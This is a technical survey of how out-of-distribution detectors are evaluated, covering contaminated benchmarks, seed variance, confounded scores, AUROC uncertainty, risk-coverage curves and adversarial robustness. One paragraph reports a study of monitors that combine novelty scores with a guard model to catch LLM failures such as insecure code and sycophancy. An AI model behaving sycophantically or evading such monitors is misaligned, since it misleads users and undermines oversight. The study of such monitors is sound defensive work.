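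### Familiar objects in "novel" sets

An image can show a familiar class even when its label is not one of the familiar classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of the usual novel datasets for ImageNet. Some "novel" classes were familiar classes under another name, such as "hayfield" for ImageNet's "hay". Other images happened to include a familiar object, such as the zebras in many of the "striped" texture images.

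If a share *p* of the images labeled novel score just like familiar ones, each of them outscores a randomly chosen familiar image only half the time. Even a detector that separates all the other novel images perfectly then has an area under the curve of only 1 − *p*/2. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags only 5% of the images that score like familiar ones.

| "Novel" dataset | Share with familiar objects | Highest AUROC | Lowest miss rate at 5% false alarms |
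|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 57% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 | 24% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 0.99 | 2% |

These limits hold only for a detector that recognises the familiar objects. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports 96.7% on Textures, well above 0.87, so its detector must rate most of the affected images as more novel than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Those ratings may be reasonable, since a close-up of stripes is hardly a typical zebra. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as familiar if it contains any familiar object, but other rules are possible. They give the example of a flying fox, which is novel, with oranges in the background, which are familiar. A user who wants to know about unknown animals would want the detector to flag this image.

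When a test treats every image in its out-of-distribution set as novel, contamination with familiar objects hurts good detectors most. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised oranges with high confidence, which counted as a miss. The weaker ResNet-50 wrongly guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for detecting a novel image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from a dataset of plants, animals and fungi, the transformer's miss rate at 5% false alarms fell by 25.6 percentage points with the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. The contaminated images had hidden part of the difference between the two models.

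Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), checking its 5,879 images in 64 classes one by one. They added artificial images like those a broken camera might produce. Many detectors failed on these supposedly easy inputs, including some that did well on natural photographs. OpenOOD v1.5 adopted NINCO but also kept 980 of SSB-hard's 1,000 categories.

Test images labelled as familiar can also show unfamiliar things. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier review had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. The annotators confirmed that 655 showed something outside those classes, found familiar objects in 962, and could not decide on the other 980. Benchmarks treat all 50,000 validation images as familiar, so a perfect detector would flag these 655 and appear to have a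 false alarm rate of 1.3%. The part of the curve below a false alarm rate of about 1% therefore means little on uncorrected ImageNet data.

These 655 images are very hard to detect as novel. Every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 51% of them at a 5% false alarm rate, and the best current classifier did 3.8 times worse than on NINCO. One reason is that people had mistaken each image for a familiar class when ImageNet was compiled. Another may be that the images come from the same source as the familiar ones. Novel images from elsewhere can differ in framing, resolution or compression, and a detector can flag them for those differences rather than for the new object.

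De la Jara and colleagues found the same picture of an igloo in ImageNet's validation set and in Places, so a detector would have had to give one image two different scores to classify both copies correctly.

### Tuning and retraining

Most detectors have settings, such as the number of nearest neighbours used. Choosing them on images from the novel test sets, as Liang and colleagues did for ODIN, produces a curve that makes the detector look better than it is. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of the extra training images belonged to the same categories as the novel test images, a related fault that turned detection into ordinary classification.

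Tuning on the test data is harmless when it favours only the competitors. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) gave four rival detectors the settings that worked best on the test images, which makes any win over them more convincing. The same paper compared its own results for six detectors with OpenOOD's on the same network. Four agreed almost exactly on near-OOD images, but the areas under the curve for far-OOD images were up to about 1.3 points lower, which the paper attributes to differences in the far-OOD image sets. Published margins between the best two methods are often smaller than 1.3 points.

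Retraining the classifier can matter far more. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. But with images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution data, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score varied by 50 points between the best and worst seeds, and its rank among seven detectors ranged from first to last. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability varied by only 3.3 points. Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining leaves the boundaries between classes much the same but rearranges the network's internal features, which distance-based scores depend on. Scores based on the output can also vary widely. Across eight training runs of a text classifier, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability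 varied by 36 points.

Fifty points is probably an extreme case. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10 three times and averaged the nearest-neighbour score's area under the curve over four far-OOD datasets. Across the three runs, that average had a standard deviation of 0.14 points. An average over four datasets varies less than a result on one, but that alone cannot explain such a large difference, so the way the network was trained must also matter. A researcher who claims that one scoring method beats another should repeat the training. A user with one finished network should test it directly, because published figures for the same architecture may not apply to it.

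### Scores that track something else

A detector can also get a high area under the curve by measuring something that happens to differ between the two groups. *OOD-RL-Bench* shows how to catch this. It tests detectors on a program that has learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Each run lasts up to 500 steps. A fault, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine control, begins at step 166, and the detector scores every step.

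One test compares a detector's scores after step 166 with its scores before it. On this test, the Lyapunov detector, which is based on how quickly neighbouring paths diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.901. The benchmark then repeats the test on runs without faults, still labelling the later steps as faulty. The AUROC should be 0.5, but the Lyapunov detector got 0.812. Its score rises as a landing proceeds, so it was largely distinguishing late steps from early ones.

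*Matched-time* testing, the fairer comparison, compares each score from a faulty run with the score at the same step of a clean run with the same random seed. Under this test, the Lyapunov detector's area under the curve fell to 0.539, close to chance. PEDM predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as its score. Its area fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, the highest of the detectors tested this way.

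In a November 2026 follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew found the problem to be common. They tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, and eight appeared to detect faults in clean runs. In a pilot study with one trained program and unmatched times, taking the program's actions into account had seemed to add 0.09 to the area under the curve. With matched times and ten separately trained programs per environment, the gain was 0.010.

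The clean-run check has an equivalent for photographs. If the novel images come from a different camera or website, the tester can collect *familiar* objects from there too and draw a curve showing how well the score separates them from the usual familiar images. An area under this curve well above 0.5 means the score varies with the source.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector with the largest area also has the lowest false alarm rate when 5% of faulty steps are missed, for all but one of the nine faults. The exception is a fault that affects a single engine command. PEDM has the largest area there, 0.636, but its false alarm rate is 87.6%. The detector with the lowest false alarm rate still reaches 76.4% and has an area of 0.489, so neither is usable. A detector can also be the best on both measures and still perform poorly. For the stuck engine control, the best detector has an area of 0.919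 but flags 51% of clean steps when it misses 5% of faulty ones.

Neither figure measures how soon a detector raises the alarm. When the fault exaggerates every movement of the spacecraft, PEDM is best by both rules, with an area of 0.927. Its actual threshold is the highest score seen in clean validation data, and at that threshold it raises its first alarm 297 steps after the fault on average, out of 334 remaining. A detector based on recent statistics of the flight has a smaller area, 0.899, but raises its first alarm after 27 steps.

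### How many inputs a curve needs

Even clean and suitable test data are only a sample. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives a standard error for the area *A* measured on *m* novel and *n* familiar inputs:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}}$$

*Q*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that two random novel inputs both outscore one familiar input, and *Q*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that one novel input outscores two familiar ones. Hanley and McNeil assumed a particular shape for the two score distributions and approximated *Q*<sub>1</sub> by *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*<sub>2</sub> by 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). For an area of 0.95 and 100 inputs in each group, *Q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.905, *Q*<sub>2</sub> is 0.926, and the standard error of the area is 0.016, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.98. With 10,000 inputs in each group, the standard error is 0.0016.

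Adding inputs to only one group helps less than it seems to, because the size of the other group limits how far the standard error can fall. With 100 novel inputs, increasing the number of familiar inputs from 100 to 9,000 lowers the standard error only from 0.016 to 0.015 by this formula, and from 0.014 to 0.010 in the model with two equal bell curves.

DeLong's method needs no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. For each novel input, the tester calculates the share of familiar inputs that score lower, and for each familiar input, the share of novel inputs that score higher. The squared standard error is the variance of the first list divided by *m*, the number of novel inputs, plus the variance of the second divided by *n*, the number of familiar inputs. In the worked example with four novel and six familiar scores, the first list is 0.667, 0.917, 1 and 1, and the second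 is 0.625, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The area of 0.896 has a standard error of 0.10, so ten scores are too few to estimate it precisely.

Two detectors tested on the same inputs need a *paired* comparison, because an unusual sample tends to help or hurt both. Suppose each area has a standard error of 0.016 and the areas differ by 0.025. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.023 and the result would be inconclusive. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.010 and the difference is clear. DeLong's test accounts for this correlation by subtracting one detector's lists of per-sample contributions to the area from the other's before calculating the variances.

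A *bootstrap* can also give an interval for the difference between two detectors, and it works for any measure, including a miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate. The tester draws a random sample from each group, with replacement and of the original size, calculates the difference between the detectors on it, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences. With 5,000 such samples, De la Jara and colleagues found that their remedy lowered MCM's average miss rate by 11.5 to 13.0 points.

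These methods account only for variation from the choice of test images. Szyc and colleagues measured that variation by drawing 10,000 novel images from a larger set 100 times, and the area under the curve varied by about one point across the draws. Retraining the network had changed it by up to 50 points.

At the ends of the curve, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of errors. A detector that misses none of 300 novel inputs may still have a true miss rate of 1%, since a detector with that rate would miss none of 300 inputs 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> = 0.049). In general, when there are no errors in *n* trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Showing that a false alarm rate is below 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 familiar inputs, even if none of them causes a false alarm.

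OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test has 9,000 familiar images, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% means nine false alarms, and a few mislabelled photographs among the nine would change the result. The three benchmarks in *OpenMIBOOD*, a collection for medical images, have only 251, 427 and 181 familiar test images. In the smallest, which uses brain scans, a false alarm rate of 5% means nine scans, and the lowest possible rate above zero is 0.55%.

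### Frames from one recording

All these formulas assume independent inputs. Neighbouring frames of a video show almost the same scene, so if one sets off a false alarm, the next probably will too. For a false alarm rate measured on recordings of *k* frames each, the effective number of inputs is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between false alarms in two frames of the same recording. With 50 recordings of 200 frames and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 frames are worth about 480 independent ones.

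The 427 familiar test images in *OpenMIBOOD*'s surgery benchmark all come from one video of a gallbladder operation. The benchmark rightly keeps each video entirely in the training, validation or test data, because otherwise the test would contain near-copies of training frames. But one test video isn't enough to calculate ρ or measure how the false alarm rate varies from patient to patient. A bootstrap over the 427 frames would give a narrow interval that describes only this operation.

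Frames from the same recording are not independent, so confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole recordings. *OOD-RL-Bench* does this with its 20 runs and reports a 95% interval of 0.761 to 0.865 for the Lyapunov detector's area on clean runs, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.027. Hanley and McNeil's formula would give a standard error of 0.004 if all 10,000 steps were treated as independent. Mittag and colleagues treat each separately trained program as one observation, because runs of the same program behave similarly. The right unit depends on what the result should apply to, such as the patient for a detector meant for new patients or the hospital for one meant for new hospitals.

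## Whether a good curve means a safe system

With enough suitable test data, an ROC curve reliably shows how well a detector separates novel inputs from familiar ones. But people usually install a detector to stop a model's mistakes, and a model can get novel inputs right and familiar ones wrong.

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. It gets all 100 wrong because they belong to none of its classes, and it also gets 4% of the 9,900 familiar inputs wrong. A perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1 and a threshold between the two groups, has this effect:

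| | Inputs | Errors without detector | Errors with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | 396 | 396 |
| Total | 10,000 | 496 | 396 |

The detector stops only a fifth of the errors. The error rate on accepted inputs falls from 4.96% to 4.00%, and better OOD detection cannot lower it further. A tester could also draw an ROC curve with the classifier's errors as the positive class. If the detector's scores for familiar inputs are unrelated to the errors among them, the 100 novel errors outrank every correct answer, and the other 396 errors outrank half of the correct answers on average. The area under this curve is then (100 + 198)/496, or 0.60, although the area under the curve for detecting novel inputs is 1.

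The benefit grows with prevalence. With 1,000 novel inputs among the 10,000, the same detector would stop 1,000 of 1,360 errors, or 74%.

A detector can also reject inputs that the model handles well. This happens when a familiar object looks unusual, as in full-spectrum tests, but not when the object belongs to a new class, because then the classifier can't give a correct answer. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 photographs. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. If 1,000 photographs at a factor of 2 count as novel, a perfect detector rejects all of them, including the 804 that the network classifies correctly.

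Models that predict numbers can also do well on novel inputs. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors alongside neural networks that predict the properties of materials. The average prediction error was larger on novel materials than on familiar ones in only 153 of its 264 settings. By contrast, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that a model for spotting abnormal brain recordings did little better than chance on novel data, so rejecting those recordings would lose very little.

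### Judging a detector by the errors it stops

Guérin and colleagues concluded that testers should measure how many of a model's errors a detector stops. In their view, OOD detection became popular as a substitute for error detection because people believed that models are right on inputs that resemble their training data and wrong on others. But models get some familiar inputs wrong and some novel ones right. It is also unclear what counts as novel, since nobody can say at which brightness a photograph of a cat becomes out-of-distribution. Errors are easier to define, and a tester with labelled data can count them.

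Guérin and colleagues tested the idea on 27 sets of novel images and two network designs, 54 cases in all. The novel images showed new classes, altered versions of familiar photographs, or photographs that an attacker had changed to mislead the network. The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the correct label, novel or familiar, for each image. In the tests with new classes, the detector let through more than 7% of the network's errors in the median case, and it did worse on the other two kinds. The 7% figure depends on the mix of inputs. In the worked example, where only 1% of inputs are novel, a perfect detector lets 80% of errors through.

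The two standards also rank real detectors differently. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the network's internal features for each class and flags inputs that fall outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching novel images.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that familiar images the classifier gets wrong can reverse which of two detectors scores better. On ImageNet, the maximum softmax probability had a miss rate at 5% false alarms that was 27.54% worse than that of GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. When the researchers removed the misclassified images from the familiar group, the maximum softmax probability was 16.55% better, because its alarms on those images no longer counted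 as mistakes.

Detecting novelty separately is still worthwhile because a tester can estimate the error rate on familiar inputs before the system goes into use, but not on novel inputs of unknown kinds. A user who accepts a 4% error rate on familiar inputs may still want a detector for novel ones. Counting errors also leaves the problem of choosing test data, because the count depends on which novel inputs the tester includes. Error-based testing has nevertheless become more common, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, treats it as an important refinement of OOD detection.

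Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors on familiar ones can call for different scores. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured how well several scores detected a CIFAR-10 classifier's errors on ordinary test images. The area under the curve for errors was 0.923 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.822 for a simple distance between features. Adding the distance to the confidence scores made them worse at detecting errors. These results come from one training run. Similarly, in the study of brain recordings, confidence predicted errors on familiar recordings, while a generative model's novelty score predicted those errors poorly but was much better at finding novel recordings. A system can therefore use a novelty score to reject unfamiliar inputs and a confidence score to identify likely errors among the rest.

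Novelty scores can also help a detector that looks for harm directly. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined them with a guard model, a classifier that screens language models for unsafe behaviour. The Mahalanobis distance helped more with insecure code, while perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is, helped more with sycophancy. The distance helped most on behaviour whose representation inside the guard model was unlike those of both the safe and the unsafe examples.

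Making the classifier more accurate does not reliably improve its detector. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same ImageNet network, each trained differently. Detectors tended to improve as accuracy rose to that of the standard version, 76.19% (a rank correlation of 0.38), but got slightly worse beyond it (−0.08). To distinguish novelty from error, the researchers calculated separate areas under the ROC curve for novel inputs against correctly classified familiar ones, novel inputs against misclassified familiar ones, and correct against incorrect answers on familiar inputs.

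### What a cat-dog classifier knows about airplanes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a classifier only on familiar classes does not reward it for learning what makes an input novel. Training a network to tell cats from dogs rewards features that differ between the two, but not features that they share and airplanes lack. If an airplane happens to have some of the features that distinguish cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a cat.

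On this view, a score based on the classifier's output measures uncertainty about which familiar class to choose, while a score based on its internal features measures how unusual those features are. Either score can be low for a novel input and high for a familiar one.

Li and colleagues tested a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of familiar images correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a broader test of 14 ImageNet models, scores based on the logits missed more than 60% of novel images on average when the threshold wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones. Detectors can also mistake familiar images for novel ones. When an ImageNet photograph contains several objects, the classifier is unsure which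 to name, and the AUROC for separating such photographs from a set of novel images was only about 0.6.

The results for text show why missing a novel input need not lead to a wrong answer. Li and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a 5% false alarm rate, scores based on the model's output did no better than chance, missing more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well answer many of those examples correctly.

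Larger models reduced the problem slowly. To estimate how much detection could still improve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar and novel images, using labelled examples of both. Even with features from a very large vision model, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult ImageNet test was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this remaining error irreducible, which is too strong. A curved boundary, such as the Mahalanobis distance produces, may separate features that a linear classifier's flat boundary cannot.

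Adding an "anything else" class helps only if its training examples resemble the novel inputs encountered in use. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as novel but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines.

A better model of the familiar data does not solve the problem either. In the earlier example, type A novel inputs lie above the familiar ones and type B below. An accurate model of the familiar inputs ranks values far from 0 in either direction as novel. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 ranks only high values as novel, so it detects type A better than the accurate model does but fails to detect type B.

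The best reply to Li and colleagues is that these scores still work on many benchmarks, as they concede and as Zhang and colleagues' results on far-OOD images show. The scores detect uncertainty and unusual features rather than novelty itself, but these often accompany novelty, especially in a network that has had to learn many features to separate many classes. The cat-dog argument proves that this association can fail, but benchmarks show that it often holds. The dispute is over whether it holds for the novel inputs a particular system will meet, which neither the argument nor a public benchmark can settle.

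### Rankings by novelty and by avoidable error

Paplhám and colleagues tested whether methods that are good at finding novel inputs are also good at finding *avoidable error*, or regret. This is the model's expected loss on an input minus the lowest expected loss any model could achieve there. Suppose 70% of people label a blurry picture "cat" and 30% label it "dog". Under the log loss, which charges a prediction the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, the best prediction is 70% cat and 30% dog. Its expected loss is

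$$-0.7\ln 0.7-0.3\ln 0.3=0.61$$

A model that predicts 95% cat and 5% dog has an expected loss of 0.93. Of this, 0.61 comes from the ambiguity of the picture and 0.32 is avoidable.

Measuring avoidable error requires many labels for each input. CIFAR-10H has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and APPA-REAL has several guesses of the person's age for each face photograph. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty estimation methods twice, once by how well they found avoidable error and once by how well they detected novel inputs. They then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

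| Ranking by avoidable error compared with | CIFAR-10H | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by near-OOD detection | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Ranking by far-OOD detection | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Ranking by detection of all expected error | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Ranking by avoidable error after retraining | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The last row shows that unstable rankings do not explain the low figures for CIFAR-10H. On a group of datasets that includes microscope images and plankton, the median correlation between avoidable error and OOD detection was 0.21. The correlation also depends on the choice of loss, and two other losses on CIFAR-10H gave values from 0.22 to 0.53. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only fourteen methods. If the methods are treated as a random sample, a value of 0.18 has a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 0.7.

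The disagreement has a theoretical basis. Avoidable error depends on the model's predictions and the correct labels, but the likelihood ratio, which is the best OOD score, depends on neither. A model can predict well in a region with little training data, and badly in a region with plenty if the correct answer changes quickly there.

Paplhám and colleagues showed that a method chosen by its AUROC for novelty may be poor at detecting avoidable errors, the mistakes that a better model would not make. They measured these errors on familiar images, so their results do not show how well any method finds errors on novel ones.

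### The risk-coverage curve

A *risk-coverage curve* shows how many errors remain after a system rejects the inputs it is least sure about. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate on those inputs. To draw the curve, the tester sorts all inputs from least to most suspicious, accepts them one at a time, and plots selective risk against coverage after each one.

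In the example with 496 errors, the perfect OOD detector has a selective risk of 4.00% at 99% coverage. If its scores for familiar inputs are unrelated to errors, the risk stays at about 4% as it rejects more inputs. A perfect error detector would also have a risk of 4.00% at 99% coverage, but its risk would fall to zero at about 95% coverage.

Gogulapati's classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A threshold on the entropy of its output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, accepted 84.82% of the images with an error rate of 2.05%. The accepted images therefore contained about 174 errors, and the 1,518 rejected images contained about 534, or three quarters of the total. Gogulapati set the threshold on 1,000 labelled images so that the true error rate on accepted inputs would be below 5% with high confidence. This guarantee does not cover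 inputs from a different distribution than those images.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that this area gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. An error in place *i* of *n* adds 1/*k* to the selective risk each time the system accepts *k* inputs, for every *k* from *i* to *n*. Its contribution to the area is therefore

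$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=i}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

In the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), with 10,000 inputs, an error on the most confident prediction counts fourteen times as much as one in the middle of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that the most confident errors were often on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. In one comparison, the system with the better AURC was less accurate and also worse at ranking its errors.

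Their correction divides the number of accepted errors by *all* inputs instead of by accepted inputs. This *generalized risk* is the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The area under the new curve, the AUGRC, has an exact formula in terms of the classifier's accuracy *a* and the AUROC for errors:

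$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{errors}})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

In the worked example, where *a* is 0.9504, a random score has an AUGRC of 2.48%, the perfect OOD detector has 2.00%, and a perfect error detector has 0.12%. When Traub and colleagues replaced the AURC with the AUGRC, the top three of 13 scores changed on five of six datasets.

The AUGRC adds little when every score comes from the same classifier. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that the accuracy is then the same for every score, so the AUGRC ranks the scores exactly as the AUROC for errors does. The AUGRC is more useful for comparing whole systems, where a better classifier can make up for a worse detector. For a system with a fixed threshold, Traub and colleagues still recommend the ordinary selective risk, because it gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong.

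### Inputs chosen to deceive

All these figures are averages over a fixed set of test inputs. If a detector catches 95% of random novel inputs, an attacker who keeps trying new ones will get past it after 20 attempts on average. An attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the score can succeed in far fewer. The average doesn't limit how often attackers succeed, because they can choose inputs that are rare in the test distribution or outside it altogether.

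*Worst-case AUROC* measures resistance to one kind of attack. The attacker may change each pixel of a novel image by at most ε and picks the version with the lowest anomaly score. The worst-case area is the probability that even this version outscores a random familiar image:

$$\text{worst-case AUROC}=P\left(\min_{\|z'-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}s(z')>s(x)\right)$$

Here *x* is a random familiar image, *z* is a random novel one, and *z*′ is any permitted alteration of *z*. Nobody can calculate the minimum exactly for a large network, but a tester can find upper and lower limits for it. Running an actual attack gives an upper limit on the worst-case area, since a better attack could lower the area further. A mathematical bound on the network's output gives a lower limit.

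In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) calculated both limits for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the novel images. They set ε to 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a change that is hard to see.

| Network | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
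| Ordinary classifier | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| ProoD | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

The ordinary classifier performs well on unaltered images, but after the attack it scores nearly every house number as more familiar than nearly every real CIFAR-10 photograph. Meinke and colleagues' method, ProoD, adds a small second network that estimates the probability *q* that an image is familiar. When *q* is low, ProoD pulls the classifier's ten probabilities towards 10% each, so its confidence is at most 0.9*q* + 0.1. The second network is simple enough that *q* can be bounded by tracking the lowest and highest possible value of every unit, layer by layer, over all permitted alterations. If *q* cannot exceed 0.2 for any permitted alteration of an image, the confidence cannot exceed 28%. ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, almost the same as the ordinary classifier's 95.01%.

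The guarantee is weak in practice. An area of 53.3% is barely above that of a random score, and Meinke and colleagues found that no method of the time could give a useful bound on the miss rate at 5% false alarms. "Worst-case" also refers only to how each picture is altered. The area is still an average over the house numbers in the test, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who starts from a different picture or changes it more than the test allows.

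A high AUROC under attack is weaker evidence of safety than a guarantee. Meinke and colleagues broke two published defences with better attacks, and *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) warns that its own attacks may overstate the safety of some methods. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, note that an attacker can also make familiar inputs look novel. Worst-case AUROC does not measure this, but the resulting false alarms could keep reviewers from reaching the real ones.

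### After the alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if it leads to a useful response. The system might pass the input to a person or a slower model, or switch to a safe state, such as stopping a vehicle. Any of these responses can fail, and a safety claim has to include their failure rates. The response must also come in time. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 56 metres during a two-second delay. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), which studies forecasts of how road users will move, therefore measures the delay between a change in conditions and the alarm. Stricter control of false alarms generally makes this delay longer.

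The system is also limited by how many alarms people can check. Suppose the detector in the worked example catches 95 of the 100 novel inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. It also flags 495 familiar inputs, which makes 590 alarms. If reviewers have time for 200 and pick them at random, they will see about 32 of the 95 novel inputs. If they handle 90% of those correctly, the system stops 29% of novel inputs, although the detector flags 95%. Checking the highest scores first would help if novel inputs are concentrated there, and the left end of the ROC curve shows whether they are.

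The harm from each miss can matter more than the number of misses. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk-coverage curve and still differ in the total harm their errors cause. For example, two systems that judge photographs of skin could make the same number of errors at the same levels of confidence, which would give them identical curves. If one labels harmless moles as dangerous and the other labels melanomas as harmless, the second is far more dangerous.

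A detector that misses 50 of 1,000 novel inputs has a miss rate of 5%, even if those 50 are the only dangerous ones. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) names critical classes in advance and uses the share of critical cases that the system accepts but misses as its main safety measure. Evaluations of out-of-distribution detectors can do the same for kinds of novel input.
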